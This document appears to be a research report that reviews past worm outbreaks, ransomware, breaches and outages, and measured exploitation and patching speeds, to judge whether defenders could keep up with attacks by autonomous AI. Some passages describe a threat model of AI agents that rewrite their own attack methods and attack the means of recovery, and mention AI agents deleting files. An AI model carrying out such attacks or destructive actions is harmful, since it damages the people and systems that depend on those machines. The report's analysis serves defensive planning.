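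Code Red defaced some websites and crashed printers and network equipment, but it did no significant damage to most infected machines. Moore and Shannon wrote that the internet had "dodged a bullet", since the same worm could have corrupted data or reformatted hard drives. On 4 August an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began using the same flaw to install a backdoor that let outsiders control the machine and that survived a restart. Administrators who had dealt with Code Red by restarting their servers were still open to this more dangerous worm, which was itself programmed to stop on 1 October.

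### Slammer, 2003

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, put its initial doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000, roughly the number of victims they identified, in under two and a half minutes. The real outbreak took longer because the copies were soon competing for bandwidth. After about three minutes they were together making 55 million infection attempts per second, and many connections could carry no more.

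Slammer's speed came from its small size and the service it attacked. A copy of Code Red had to contact a target and wait for a reply before it could send itself. Slammer fit into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine made an average of about 4,000 attempts per second, compared with about 11 for Code Red.

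Nobody could have organised a response in the ten minutes Slammer took to spread, at half past midnight on the American east coast. Within an hour many network operators were blocking the port Slammer used, but Moore and colleagues concluded that this "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The blocking did relieve the network congestion that caused the harm, which ended most of the disruption within hours. The congestion had disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and some Bank of America cash machines, and had led to flight cancellations.

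Even this partial success depended on the worm using a channel that few critical services needed, so operators could block it with little disruption. If Slammer had attacked ordinary web servers, blocking its traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Some internet providers had faced this choice with Code Red and temporarily cut off web traffic to and from their customers.

The patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited was about six months old when the worm struck. Microsoft had released it before the flaw became public in July 2002, and it protected everyone who installed it, however fast the worm spread. Slammer therefore does not prove that defenders cannot keep up with fast attacks, although it is sometimes cited as proof. It did show that people could not contain such an outbreak by hand once it had begun, so Moore and colleagues called for defences that detect and block worms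 automatically.

Slammer did limited damage mainly because it had no destructive payload, meaning code that does harm once the worm is inside a machine. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Reinstalling the software would then have taken far longer than blocking a channel, and patching would not have recovered any data without a backup. Moore and colleagues also described a variant that stops transmitting once it has infected every machine it can reach. They estimated that if Slammer had spread for only ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

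### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry had a destructive payload, which encrypted the files on each infected machine and demanded money for the key. It spread using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March. The worm appeared on Friday 12 May and infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours.

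When it started on a new machine, each copy of the worm first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. If the address answered, the copy shut down. Otherwise, it encrypted files and looked for other machines to infect. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address while examining the worm and registered it to count the infected machines, without knowing that this would stop new copies. From then on, new copies that could reach the address shut down before doing any damage.

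Halstead and Righetti describe this kill switch as accidental. A common explanation is that the worm was meant to stay inactive when researchers examined it, since the artificial networks they use often answer requests for addresses that do not exist. Registering the address produced the same kind of answer across the internet. Hutchins has suggested, based on other flaws in the code, that the worm escaped before its authors meant to release it. If so, a finished version might not have had the switch.

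The switch slowed the encryption of files but did not end it. It did not restore files the worm had already encrypted, so their owners needed a backup to recover them. Copies on networks without direct internet access could not reach the registered address and kept encrypting files. Within days other people released altered versions that checked a different address or none at all. Permanent protection still required the patch, and Microsoft even issued one for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. Halstead and Righetti put the economic damage at roughly $1 billion. The worm was still spreading when Hutchins registered the address, so a delay of a few hours could have made the damage much greater.

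Hutchins's success was only partly luck. His job included registering addresses found in malicious software, and he acted on the day the worm appeared. But this worked only because the attackers had built in a way to turn off the worm from outside and had not protected it.

### Why large worms became rare

WannaCry was unusual for its time. Halstead and Righetti examined Tom Johansmeyer's data set of major cyberattacks between 1998 and 2023 for which a public source claims more than $800 million in damage. Of the 17 worms in it, 13 date from 1999 to 2004 and only four from later years: Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Most of the damage claims are impossible to verify, and Halstead and Righetti think many are far too high. But they found no reason to expect the exaggeration to have changed over time, and separate counts of infected machines confirm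 that many of the early worms were large. They conclude that highly damaging worms did become less common.

Changes to default settings probably explain much of it. Most early worms travelled by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that was blocking more than 90 per cent of unwanted mail by the following year. In 2003 it also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, citing the worm attacks. In 2004 it made automatic patching the default for Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date machines from 5 to 90 per cent. This dealt with the problem Code Red had exposed, because a computer could now receive the patch even if the office worker using it did not know it was running a web server.

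Writing a successful worm also became harder. Halstead and Righetti cite a study in which the average effort behind a malicious program rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU, which infected around 50 million machines in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. WannaCry and NotPetya required at least a person-year of work at the level of a state agency, mostly to develop the exploits. Before 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected many thousands of machines. The only worms in the data set since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, and both used exploits leaked from a government.

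The strongest historical evidence that defenders learn from attacks is a large software company's response to a series of worms that embarrassed it. The company changed the settings on hundreds of millions of machines, and people with modest skills could no longer cause outbreaks of that size.

Another possible explanation is that attackers lost interest in conspicuous worms. Conficker infected about ten million machines in 2008, four years after automatic patching became the default, so large worms were evidently still possible. Its operators built a network of hijacked computers but never used it for a significant attack because, Halstead and Righetti report, they feared prosecution. Criminals who make money from hijacked machines also have good reason to avoid attention. The rising cost of writing malicious software could also partly reflect more ambitious programs. Both explanations are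 probably partly true, but the link between the worms and Microsoft's changes is well documented, while the change in criminals' preferences is harder to measure.

Learning was slow. After the Morris worm and another break-in later the same month, the US defence research agency DARPA set up an emergency response centre, CERT, to coordinate future work. Fifteen years later, Spafford judged that the situation was "not much improved". CERT was publishing warnings weeks or months after they had appeared on public mailing lists, if it published them at all. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws were buffer overflows, the kind of programming mistake that had let the Morris worm in through the finger service. The internet had become more fragile in one respect, because many more machines now ran the same operating system. In 1988, the variety of systems had kept the worm out of at least 90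 per cent of machines.

Spafford's verdict was accurate about the previous decade but too pessimistic about the next, because he wrote in 2003, just before Microsoft's changes took effect. A single outbreak in 1988 had led to a response centre and some new laws, but the most important reform came only after several years of repeated and costly outbreaks.

### How much of the credit belongs to responders

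The four endings look different once the contributions of responders and attackers are side by side.

| Worm | What ended the rapid spread | Age of the patch at the outbreak | What the attacker did or failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Patches and disconnected machines, over two days | No patch yet | Included no code to damage files |
| Code Red | The worm's own timer | 23 days | Set an end date and left data alone |
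| Slammer | A lack of new targets | About six months | Included no destructive payload |
| WannaCry | Hutchins's registration of a web address | About two months | Left an unprotected kill switch |

Responders ended the Morris outbreak largely through their own work, and Hutchins ended most of WannaCry with unintended help from its authors. Code Red's first outbreak and Slammer would have stopped growing at about the same time without any response. Responders did foil Code Red's attack on the White House website and clear Slammer's traffic from the network, but neither case is evidence that people can halt a fast worm before it reaches most of its targets.

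The low level of permanent damage is even weaker evidence of how well response worked. Only four of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset destroyed, encrypted or corrupted data: ILOVEYOU and SirCam among the early ones, and the two from 2017. The other 13 mostly caused harm by clogging networks, sending spam or attacking particular websites, all of which stops when someone removes the worm. Defenders also can't assume that attackers will be restrained. By Halstead and Righetti's reading, the attackers behind about a quarter of the worms may have aimed for widespread destruction, and the motive for nearly a third is unknown.

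A more optimistic argument is that defenders could reasonably plan on finding some weakness in an attack, because an author cannot test a worm on the whole internet before releasing it. All four worms contained serious mistakes: the Morris worm overloaded its hosts, the first Code Red kept attacking the same addresses, Slammer had two programming errors in the code that chose its targets, and WannaCry had a kill switch.

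However, these mistakes did not always help the defence. Slammer's errors restricted each copy to a limited set of addresses, but copies started at different points and together could still reach the whole internet. The errors mainly made it harder for researchers to list the infected machines. Most of the damage from the Morris worm was the overload it caused. Many later worms also did considerable unintended harm, because worms are hard to control after release.

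Any list of famous outbreaks is also biased against defenders. A worm that fails because most machines already have the patch infects few victims and nobody studies it, so nobody knows how many outbreaks automatic patching has prevented. The long gap between Conficker and WannaCry suggests the number may be large. The historical evidence is therefore stronger for patching before an attack than for responding during one, but patching only protects against flaws that someone has already found and fixed.

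How far this record applies to autonomous AI depends partly on whether the AI can correct its own mistakes. None of the four worms could change its own code after release. The original Code Red had little effect on the wider internet, but a version without its faulty address list appeared a week later, and the number of victims rose to 359,000. An AI agent that could notice its own failures and rewrite its methods might need much less than a week, leaving defenders less time to exploit each mistake.

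## Attacks and outages whose damage outlasted the fix

Stopping a worm or withdrawing a faulty program does not repair the machines already damaged. An accident in July 2024 showed unusually clearly how long repairs take, because no attacker was interfering with them.

### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a small update meant to help Falcon spot new attack techniques. The update supplied 21 input values where Falcon expected 20, so Falcon tried to read memory outside its permitted range and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows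 computers, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported.

Machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. For many others, the withdrawal came too late because the computer crashed, restarted, loaded the faulty file and crashed again. Some could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, so CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a workaround that required someone to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. The company introduced automated repair on 22 July. More than 97 per cent of Windows machines running Falcon were online by the afternoon of 24 July, US Pacific time, and about 99 per cent five days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

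The fix therefore took 78 minutes, while recovery to 97 per cent took almost six days, over 100 times as long. That figure overstates the recovery because it covers every Windows machine with Falcon, including those that never crashed. If a third of them had crashed, for example, the missing 3 per cent would be 9 per cent of the crashed machines.

Conditions for repair were also nearly ideal. CrowdStrike identified the faulty file within 78 minutes, the remedy was to delete it, the owners' data was intact, and nobody was trying to break the machines again. An attacker who wanted lasting damage could remove each of these advantages.

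The outage also complicates the case for faster patching. In Lohn and Jackson's model, installing patches faster reduced exposure more than writing them faster did, and CrowdStrike could already deliver its updates very quickly. Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but they still received the small updates. A bug in the program that checked these updates before release let the faulty one through. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when to install them. Staged release would probably have spared most of the 8.5 million machines, but during an attack it would delay protection for machines in the later stages.

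### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, attackers released the NotPetya worm through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a company's network, it spread using the same leaked exploit as WannaCry. Microsoft had released a patch against that exploit more than three months earlier, but NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones. It then made the whole disk unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back.

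Halstead and Righetti note that the worm infected the Danish shipping company Maersk because one computer in its Ukrainian operation had M.E.Doc installed. Adam Banks, a former head of security at Maersk, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that he decided to shut down the whole network after the operations centre reported that parts of the business were unexpectedly logging off. The shutdown took six to eight hours. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

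Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and central data storage survived, so it could still recover data from backups. But the index to those backups was on an infected server, and the worm had destroyed almost every copy of the company's Active Directory. A Windows network can't function without this database of users and their permissions. The worm could reach Maersk's copies because the servers holding them were all connected to the network. Andy Powell, who later became Maersk's head of security, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO says NotPeyta devastated several unnamed US firms* that NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups.

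One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline before the worm arrived. A local administrator removed the disk, and Maersk's corporate jet collected the administrator and the disk. Halstead and Righetti, following Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, place the server in Ghana, as does BrightTALK's *IN THE WAKE*, the announcement of a talk by another former Maersk security chief. Banks and Powell both place it in Lagos, Nigeria, but they disagree about how much depended on the disk, which matters more than the location. Powell called it the only reason Maersk could recover, according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, while Banks thinks it saved up to four weeks. If Banks is right, his staff could have rebuilt the directory without the disk, and the power cut only shortened the recovery.

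Published recovery times for Maersk range from nine days to three months because they measure recovery to different points. Powell said restoring Active Directory took nine days. The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reported two weeks of disruption. Banks said the business took three months to recover fully.

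Ten days was still quick for a job that Snabe thought would normally take six months. Banks had 2,000 technical staff of his own, another 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, and engineers borrowed from companies that the worm had not hit. Meanwhile, employees moved cargo using WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, and the company's volume fell by only 20 per cent, according to remarks by Snabe quoted in Supply Chain Dive.

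Ukraine suffered far more. Halstead and Righetti cite a Ukrainian official who said that about 10 per cent of the country's computers failed that day and that half of these were beyond repair. The worm infected 70 per cent of the post office's computers, even though staff tried to shut them down after discovering the attack.

### What NotPetya cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, about $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser. Halstead and Righetti found no public calculation behind it. In the academic literature, they found only one estimate with a published method, the $9.1 billion that Crosignani and colleagues (2023) calculated by adding two amounts.

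Eight companies that the NotPetya worm hit directly, including Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, reported $1.8 billion in losses. Their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits. Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 such customers and compared the change in their earnings with that of similar firms in the same industry and country that were unconnected to a victim. Earnings as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points more at the customers. The same comparison for 320 suppliers found no significant effect. Four fifths of the estimated damage therefore fell on companies that could not have prevented it by patching their own machines.

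This total could be too high. If a customer of Maersk lost business to a rival, the comparison counts the difference between them as damage, although society may have lost little. Some of the reported losses were also sales that were only delayed by a few months. But the estimate leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti's rough adjustment for this raises the total to $17 billion.

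Their second method started from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost his country 0.5 per cent of its GDP. Divided among about 500,000 infections, that is about $1,100 per machine. They raised this amount for richer countries in proportion to income and reached a world total of $2.6 billion. But the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary", and the number of infections is based on one anonymous expert's experience of the clean-up. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the first method and estimate the damage to be on the order of $10 billion. They add that dollars understate the harm to Ukrainians, because losing a given sum was a greater hardship for them than for people in richer countries.

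Even a single company's losses are hard to estimate. Maersk first put its own at $200 million to $300 million, then at $250 million to $300 million, as *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reported. Eight years later Banks put them at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Powell said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* that bigger companies had suffered worse and been less open about it. If other victims' first figures were similarly low, the estimate of $1.8 billion in direct losses would be much too low. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the agreement between Bossert's figure and the academic one is weak confirmation, because nobody knows what Bossert's figure includes.

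### Conficker's surviving infections

In October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the Conficker worm began exploiting about a month later. By early 2009, a group of companies and researchers had begun registering the web addresses that infected machines would contact for instructions. This largely cut off the operators and contained the worm within months of the outbreak.

Six years after that takeover, researchers at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected machines. If the outbreak began with ten million and machines were cleaned at a constant rate, the average machine stayed infected for about 2.6 years, though this figure is rough because the two counts used different methods. The worm had switched off automatic updates and blocked access to security companies' websites, so infected machines, like those that crashed in 2024, could not easily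 receive a repair. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found that these had no visible effect on the cleaning rate.

The surviving copies of Conficker did little harm because their operators had abandoned them. The worm is therefore good evidence that eradication can fail for years after containment succeeds, but weak evidence that such a failure is dangerous. It also depended on getting instructions from web addresses that defenders could predict and register in advance. Defenders could not have neutralised the copies so easily if each had been able to act without instructions.

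### The theft of US personnel records

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps files on federal employees. In 2014 it also held security clearance applications, which list applicants' relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental-health treatment. Intruders whom US officials linked to China copied these background files in the summer of 2014, and OPM discovered the intrusion in April 2015. The stolen files covered 21.5 million people, and the intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

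OPM removed the intruders after discovering them. That summer it closed its online system for background checks for almost four weeks to repair a flaw. The repair protected future applicants, but the intruders had taken the background files about eight months before anyone raised an alarm. Congress later paid for years of identity protection for the victims, which can reduce fraud but does not stop a foreign intelligence service from reading the files.

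Halstead and Righetti cite a US government review that put the cost of the breach at $760 million. Such an estimate can include new equipment and services for victims, but nobody outside the intelligence service that holds the files can put a dollar value on their use in identifying or blackmailing officials. Some of the information loses value as people move house, pay off debts and retire, but fingerprints remain useful for life because people cannot change them as they would a password.

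### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American clinics, pharmacies and insurers. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They copied data for nine days and then encrypted the company's systems. The company discovered the encryption on 21 February and cut its external connections that day. No patch would have kept the criminals out, because they had a valid password.

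Containment took hours, but it also stopped the service that much of American health care relied on to get paid. Pharmacies could send most claims again after about two weeks. The main systems for medical claims began to return in the second half of March, and the last parts of the clearing service came back only in November. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom but still did not secure the data, since a second group later claimed to have a copy and demanded more money. The stolen records concern about 190 million people.

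UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3 billion, which leaves out the losses of clinics and patients. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 per cent of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. Hospitals seeking financial relief had some reason to stress the harm, and the survey can't establish how many patients were lastingly harmed. Clinics eventually received most of the delayed payments, but these could not undo any harm to patients whose treatment had been held up.

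### The Ukrainian power grid, 2015

Sandworm, the group behind NotPetya, had earlier attacked Ukraine's electricity supply. Nussbaum notes in a review of Greenberg's book that many analysts link the group to Russian military intelligence. On 23 December 2015, Sandworm took over the control screens of three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

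Engineers restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which they could do without first understanding or removing the malicious software. But the attackers had also wiped control-room computers and overwritten the built-in software of devices that connect the substations to the control room. The companies could not repair these devices remotely and had to replace them. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff continued to operate some breakers by hand.

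Published accounts contain no reliable figure for the financial damage. The blackout was short largely because the Ukrainian grid was old and still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them. A more automated network might have taken longer to restore, even with better computer security.

### Three kinds of lasting harm

These cases contain harms that differ in what it takes to undo them.

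| Kind of harm | What undoes it | Examples | What limits it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to reverse | Time and labour | Crashed Falcon machines, Conficker infections, interrupted medical payments | Manual procedures, trained staff, remote repair |
| Reversible only by replacement | New equipment or a surviving copy | Maersk's Active Directory, the Ukrainian substation devices | Spare parts, offline backups |
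| Irreversible | Nothing | The OPM files, data without a backup, harm from missed treatment | Holding less data, early detection, alternative ways to provide care |

A single attack can cause all three. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare interrupted payments, forced the company to rebuild systems and stole medical records that it cannot recall.

When data is wiped, the kind of harm depends as much on the victim's preparations as on the attack. A company that loses a server needs only time to recover if it has a working backup and a spare machine. If it has neither but someone else holds a copy, it needs a replacement from outside. If nobody holds a copy, the data is lost for good. Without the disk that survived the power cut, Maersk's directory would have been lost for good, unless Banks's staff could have reconstructed it. Preparations matter in the same way for the files that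 AI agents have since deleted by mistake.

Delay can also turn reversible harm into irreversible harm. A clinic can survive a week without payment more easily than two months, and a patient can usually wait longer for a bill than for a drug. Fast recovery therefore prevents some irreversible harm, as faster cleaning did in the epidemic model.

### The case that societies can absorb such losses

One argument that incident response can keep up with autonomous AI is that societies absorbed every one of these losses. Ten billion dollars was about 0.01 per cent of the world's annual output in 2017. Maersk's loss of up to $300 million was less than 4 per cent of its revenue for one quarter. If the Ukrainian officials' figures are roughly right, Ukraine permanently lost 5 per cent of its computers in a day but only 0.5 per cent of a year's output. People found substitutes for the computers, such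 as paper notes at the ports and hand-operated breakers at the substations. Victims also learned from the attacks. Maersk, for instance, now stresses offline backups.

This reply is strong for the economy as a whole, and it would hold even for a much worse worm. Halstead and Righetti note that NotPetya used its leaked exploit only within networks, and that its creators could easily have made it spread between networks, as WannaCry did. They estimate the cost of such a worm in two ways. Replacing 5 per cent of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, although they give the total as $25 billion, and this excludes lost business. Applying Ukraine's loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP to the whole world gives $408 billion. Their overall estimate for a worst-case worm is on the order of $100 billion, which is ten times NotPetya's actual damage but only about 0.1 per cent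 of world output.

The averages don't show how much each victim relied on others that were unharmed. Maersk recovered quickly because IBM, Deloitte and many other firms were still working and could lend it people. If 12,000 people spent ten days reinstalling 49,000 servers and PCs, each machine took about two and a half days of one person's work. At that rate, a million people would need eight months to reinstall 100 million wiped computers. The true time per machine should be lower, since some of the 12,000 did other work and many companies can use the same standard installation. But equipment could also run short. Maersk planned to send its new software to its offices on USB sticks, but the shops did not have enough, even though most of the world's companies were unharmed.

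A larger attack would thus add victims and also slow each one's recovery, because the organizations that lend staff and supply equipment would themselves be waiting for help. None of the six cases came close to that point, so they provide little evidence of how large an attack would have to be to reach it.

### The shocks missing from the record

The optimist's evidence that societies recover from attacks is subject to selection bias, because historians can study only the shocks that societies survived. Strictly, this bias excludes only attacks bad enough to leave nobody to write about them. A trillion-dollar attack would have left plenty of survivors and records, so we can infer from its absence that such attacks were uncommon under past conditions.

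The historical record does not show how uncommon trillion-dollar attacks are. None occurred in the 38 years from the Morris worm in 1988 to the end of 2025. If the annual chance was constant, that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above 7.6 per cent a year. At that rate, an attack of that size would be more likely than not within a decade. Data on smaller disasters is also sparse. Halstead and Righetti derive an annual rate of about 13 per cent for data-damaging worms that cost at least a billion dollars, but they have only two cases since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya.

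A more serious difficulty is that past attackers had limited aims. OPM's intruders wanted information and had good reason to leave its computers running. The Change Healthcare criminals wanted a ransom, which a company can pay only if it survives. Conficker's operators seem to have feared prosecution. Sandworm left most of the Ukrainian grid alone in 2015 and focused on one country in 2017, and the CrowdStrike outage had no attacker at all. These incidents show how much damage people chose or happened to do, which may be much less than they could have done.

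An optimist can argue that attackers have reasons to limit their aims. States fear retaliation, criminals need customers who can pay, and an AI system might need working computers, electricity and people to achieve its goals. Defences have also improved. Halstead and Righetti think that modern monitoring would make it harder for a worm like NotPetya to spread today, and they use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the damage. These are reasonable grounds for expecting most future attacks to stay limited, but they concern motives and defences, and the history of recoveries adds little support for them.

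Of these cases, NotPetya came closest to an attack on the means of recovery. Its creators targeted online backups, and the malware destroyed every copy of Maersk's directory that was connected to the network. One copy survived because an unplanned power cut had taken it offline.

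## Measured speeds of exploitation and patching

Many machines were still unpatched when NotPetya spread, more than three months after Microsoft released the patch. Owners often still take that long to install patches. Attackers have become much faster and sometimes start exploiting a flaw weeks before it is disclosed. But analysts measure the two speeds on different flaws and at different firms, so the gap is hard to state precisely.

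### How soon attackers use a flaw

Any figure for time to exploit is provisional, because someone may later find evidence of an earlier attack in old logs. The average includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

The best-known series on the time between a patch or disclosure and the first known attack comes from Google's threat analysts, who measured a mean of 63 days in 2018. The mean has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the 2025 mean as an estimated −7 days, a figure from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant. The minus sign, which some retellings drop, means that the first known attack came on average a week before the patch or disclosure.

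The figures in Mandiant (2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Organisations that hire such investigators have often faced capable intruders, including espionage groups that target routers and remote-access devices because standard monitoring software does not run on them. The sample therefore probably contains more zero-days than a random sample of attacks would.

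A few very early attacks can pull the mean down to −7 days even if attackers usually don't beat the patch. Suppose they first used three flaws 60 days before disclosure, 5 days after it and 34 days after it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is +5 days. The security company Rapid7 measures how long the US cybersecurity agency CISA takes to add a flaw to its public list of exploited flaws, and these figures are also skewed. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, so these values are bound to be later than Mandiant's.

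Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard, estimated an average of one week from disclosure to confirmed exploitation in 2025. Mandiant's figure for the same year was minus one week.

A single flaw can have two very different times to exploit, depending on which exploit is counted. On 28 April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage websites, warned providers of a flaw that let outsiders in without a password. The head of one provider, KnownHost, said his company had seen attempts to exploit it since 23 February, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). That makes the time to exploit −64 days, a head start for whoever already knew of the flaw. Measured to the first public exploit, it was +27 hours, by the timeline in rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes*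 (2026). The patch came four and a half hours after the warning, so providers had the rest of those 27 hours to install it before anyone could download a working attack.

### How long owners take to install a patch

The credit-rating company Moody's published a report on patching in October 2026, using February 2026 data from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. The data covers flaws disclosed in the previous two years. Half of the flaws known to be under attack were still open 87 days after disclosure, and the median for other flaws was 107 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Verizon's 2026 breach report gives a shorter median of 43 days, up from 32 days in the previous edition.

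Both of Moody's medians are close to the 100 days that Lohn and Jackson took from a 2015 study. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that installation has sped up as exploitation has. Owners seem to install patches only a little faster when there is evidence of real attacks, since Moody's median was 20 days shorter in those cases.

People can patch much faster in an emergency. In March 2021 Microsoft released patches for its Exchange mail servers while attackers were breaking into them, and owners patched about 80 per cent of the servers within ten days. If the number of unpatched servers falls exponentially, that pace means an average wait of about six days, compared with 144 days in Lohn and Jackson's model. Automatic updates can be faster still because nobody has to decide to install them, which is why they made such a difference to Windows XP.

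At a constant pace, 4 per cent of the Exchange servers would have remained unpatched after 20 days and under 1 per cent after 30. In practice, patching usually slows because attentive owners patch first, so the remaining machines increasingly belong to people who don't know they run the software, can't interrupt it or no longer receive updates. Some of these machines are never patched, which is one reason to report medians, since even one such machine makes the average wait infinite.

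Web servers that run the programming language PHP are especially slow to move to new versions. When the PHP project released emergency patches in October 2026, 73 per cent of installations ran versions it no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The project's *News Archive* (2026) lists full releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and minimal source-code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Anyone running a version older than 7.4 had to upgrade or depend on whether their Linux supplier had adapted the fix.

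### Why the published figures cannot be subtracted

| Source | Interval | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch or disclosure to first known attack | Investigations of targeted attacks, 2025 | Mean −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure to confirmed attack | Flaws with a confirmed attack, 2025 | Average +7 days |
| Rapid7 | Time to listing by CISA | Flaws on CISA's list | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 |
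| Moody's | Disclosure to patching | Flaws in Bitsight's data, known to be under attack | Median 87 days |

Subtracting −7 from 87 gives 94 days, but that isn't how long a typical machine is open to attack. One figure is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different sets of flaws, those in Mandiant's investigations and those in Bitsight's data. The subtraction also assumes that every machine is attacked as soon as the first one is. When spies first use a zero-day against a ministry, a bakery with the same software is in little danger that day. However, a firm that patches within a week is too late if criminals attack every reachable machine on the first day. To measure the gap, an analyst would need the dates of attempted attacks and of patch installation for the same machines. The PHP emergency supplied unusually detailed records of the attacks, but not of patch installation.

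### PHP2Shell, hour by hour

About 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. Two PHP flaws that researchers named PHP2Shell could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. They affected versions going back to 5.4, which is more than a decade old. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* reports estimates ranging from two million to over five million exposed machines.

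A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The project planned to release the patches at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's timeline of what happened instead. The table adds attack records from Amazon and the security company OffSeq, which both run decoy servers to attract intruders.

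| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sat 17 Oct | An Amazon decoy receives an attempt to exploit the flaws, which Amazon does not yet notice |
| Tue 20 Oct, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming patches and moves their release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread |
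| 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive the first request that resembles an attack |
| Wed 21 Oct, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys begin to receive further exploit attempts |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes corrected versions over six hours before the agreed time |
| 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |
| 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys receive the first request with the attack's most distinctive feature |

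The release time comes from a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

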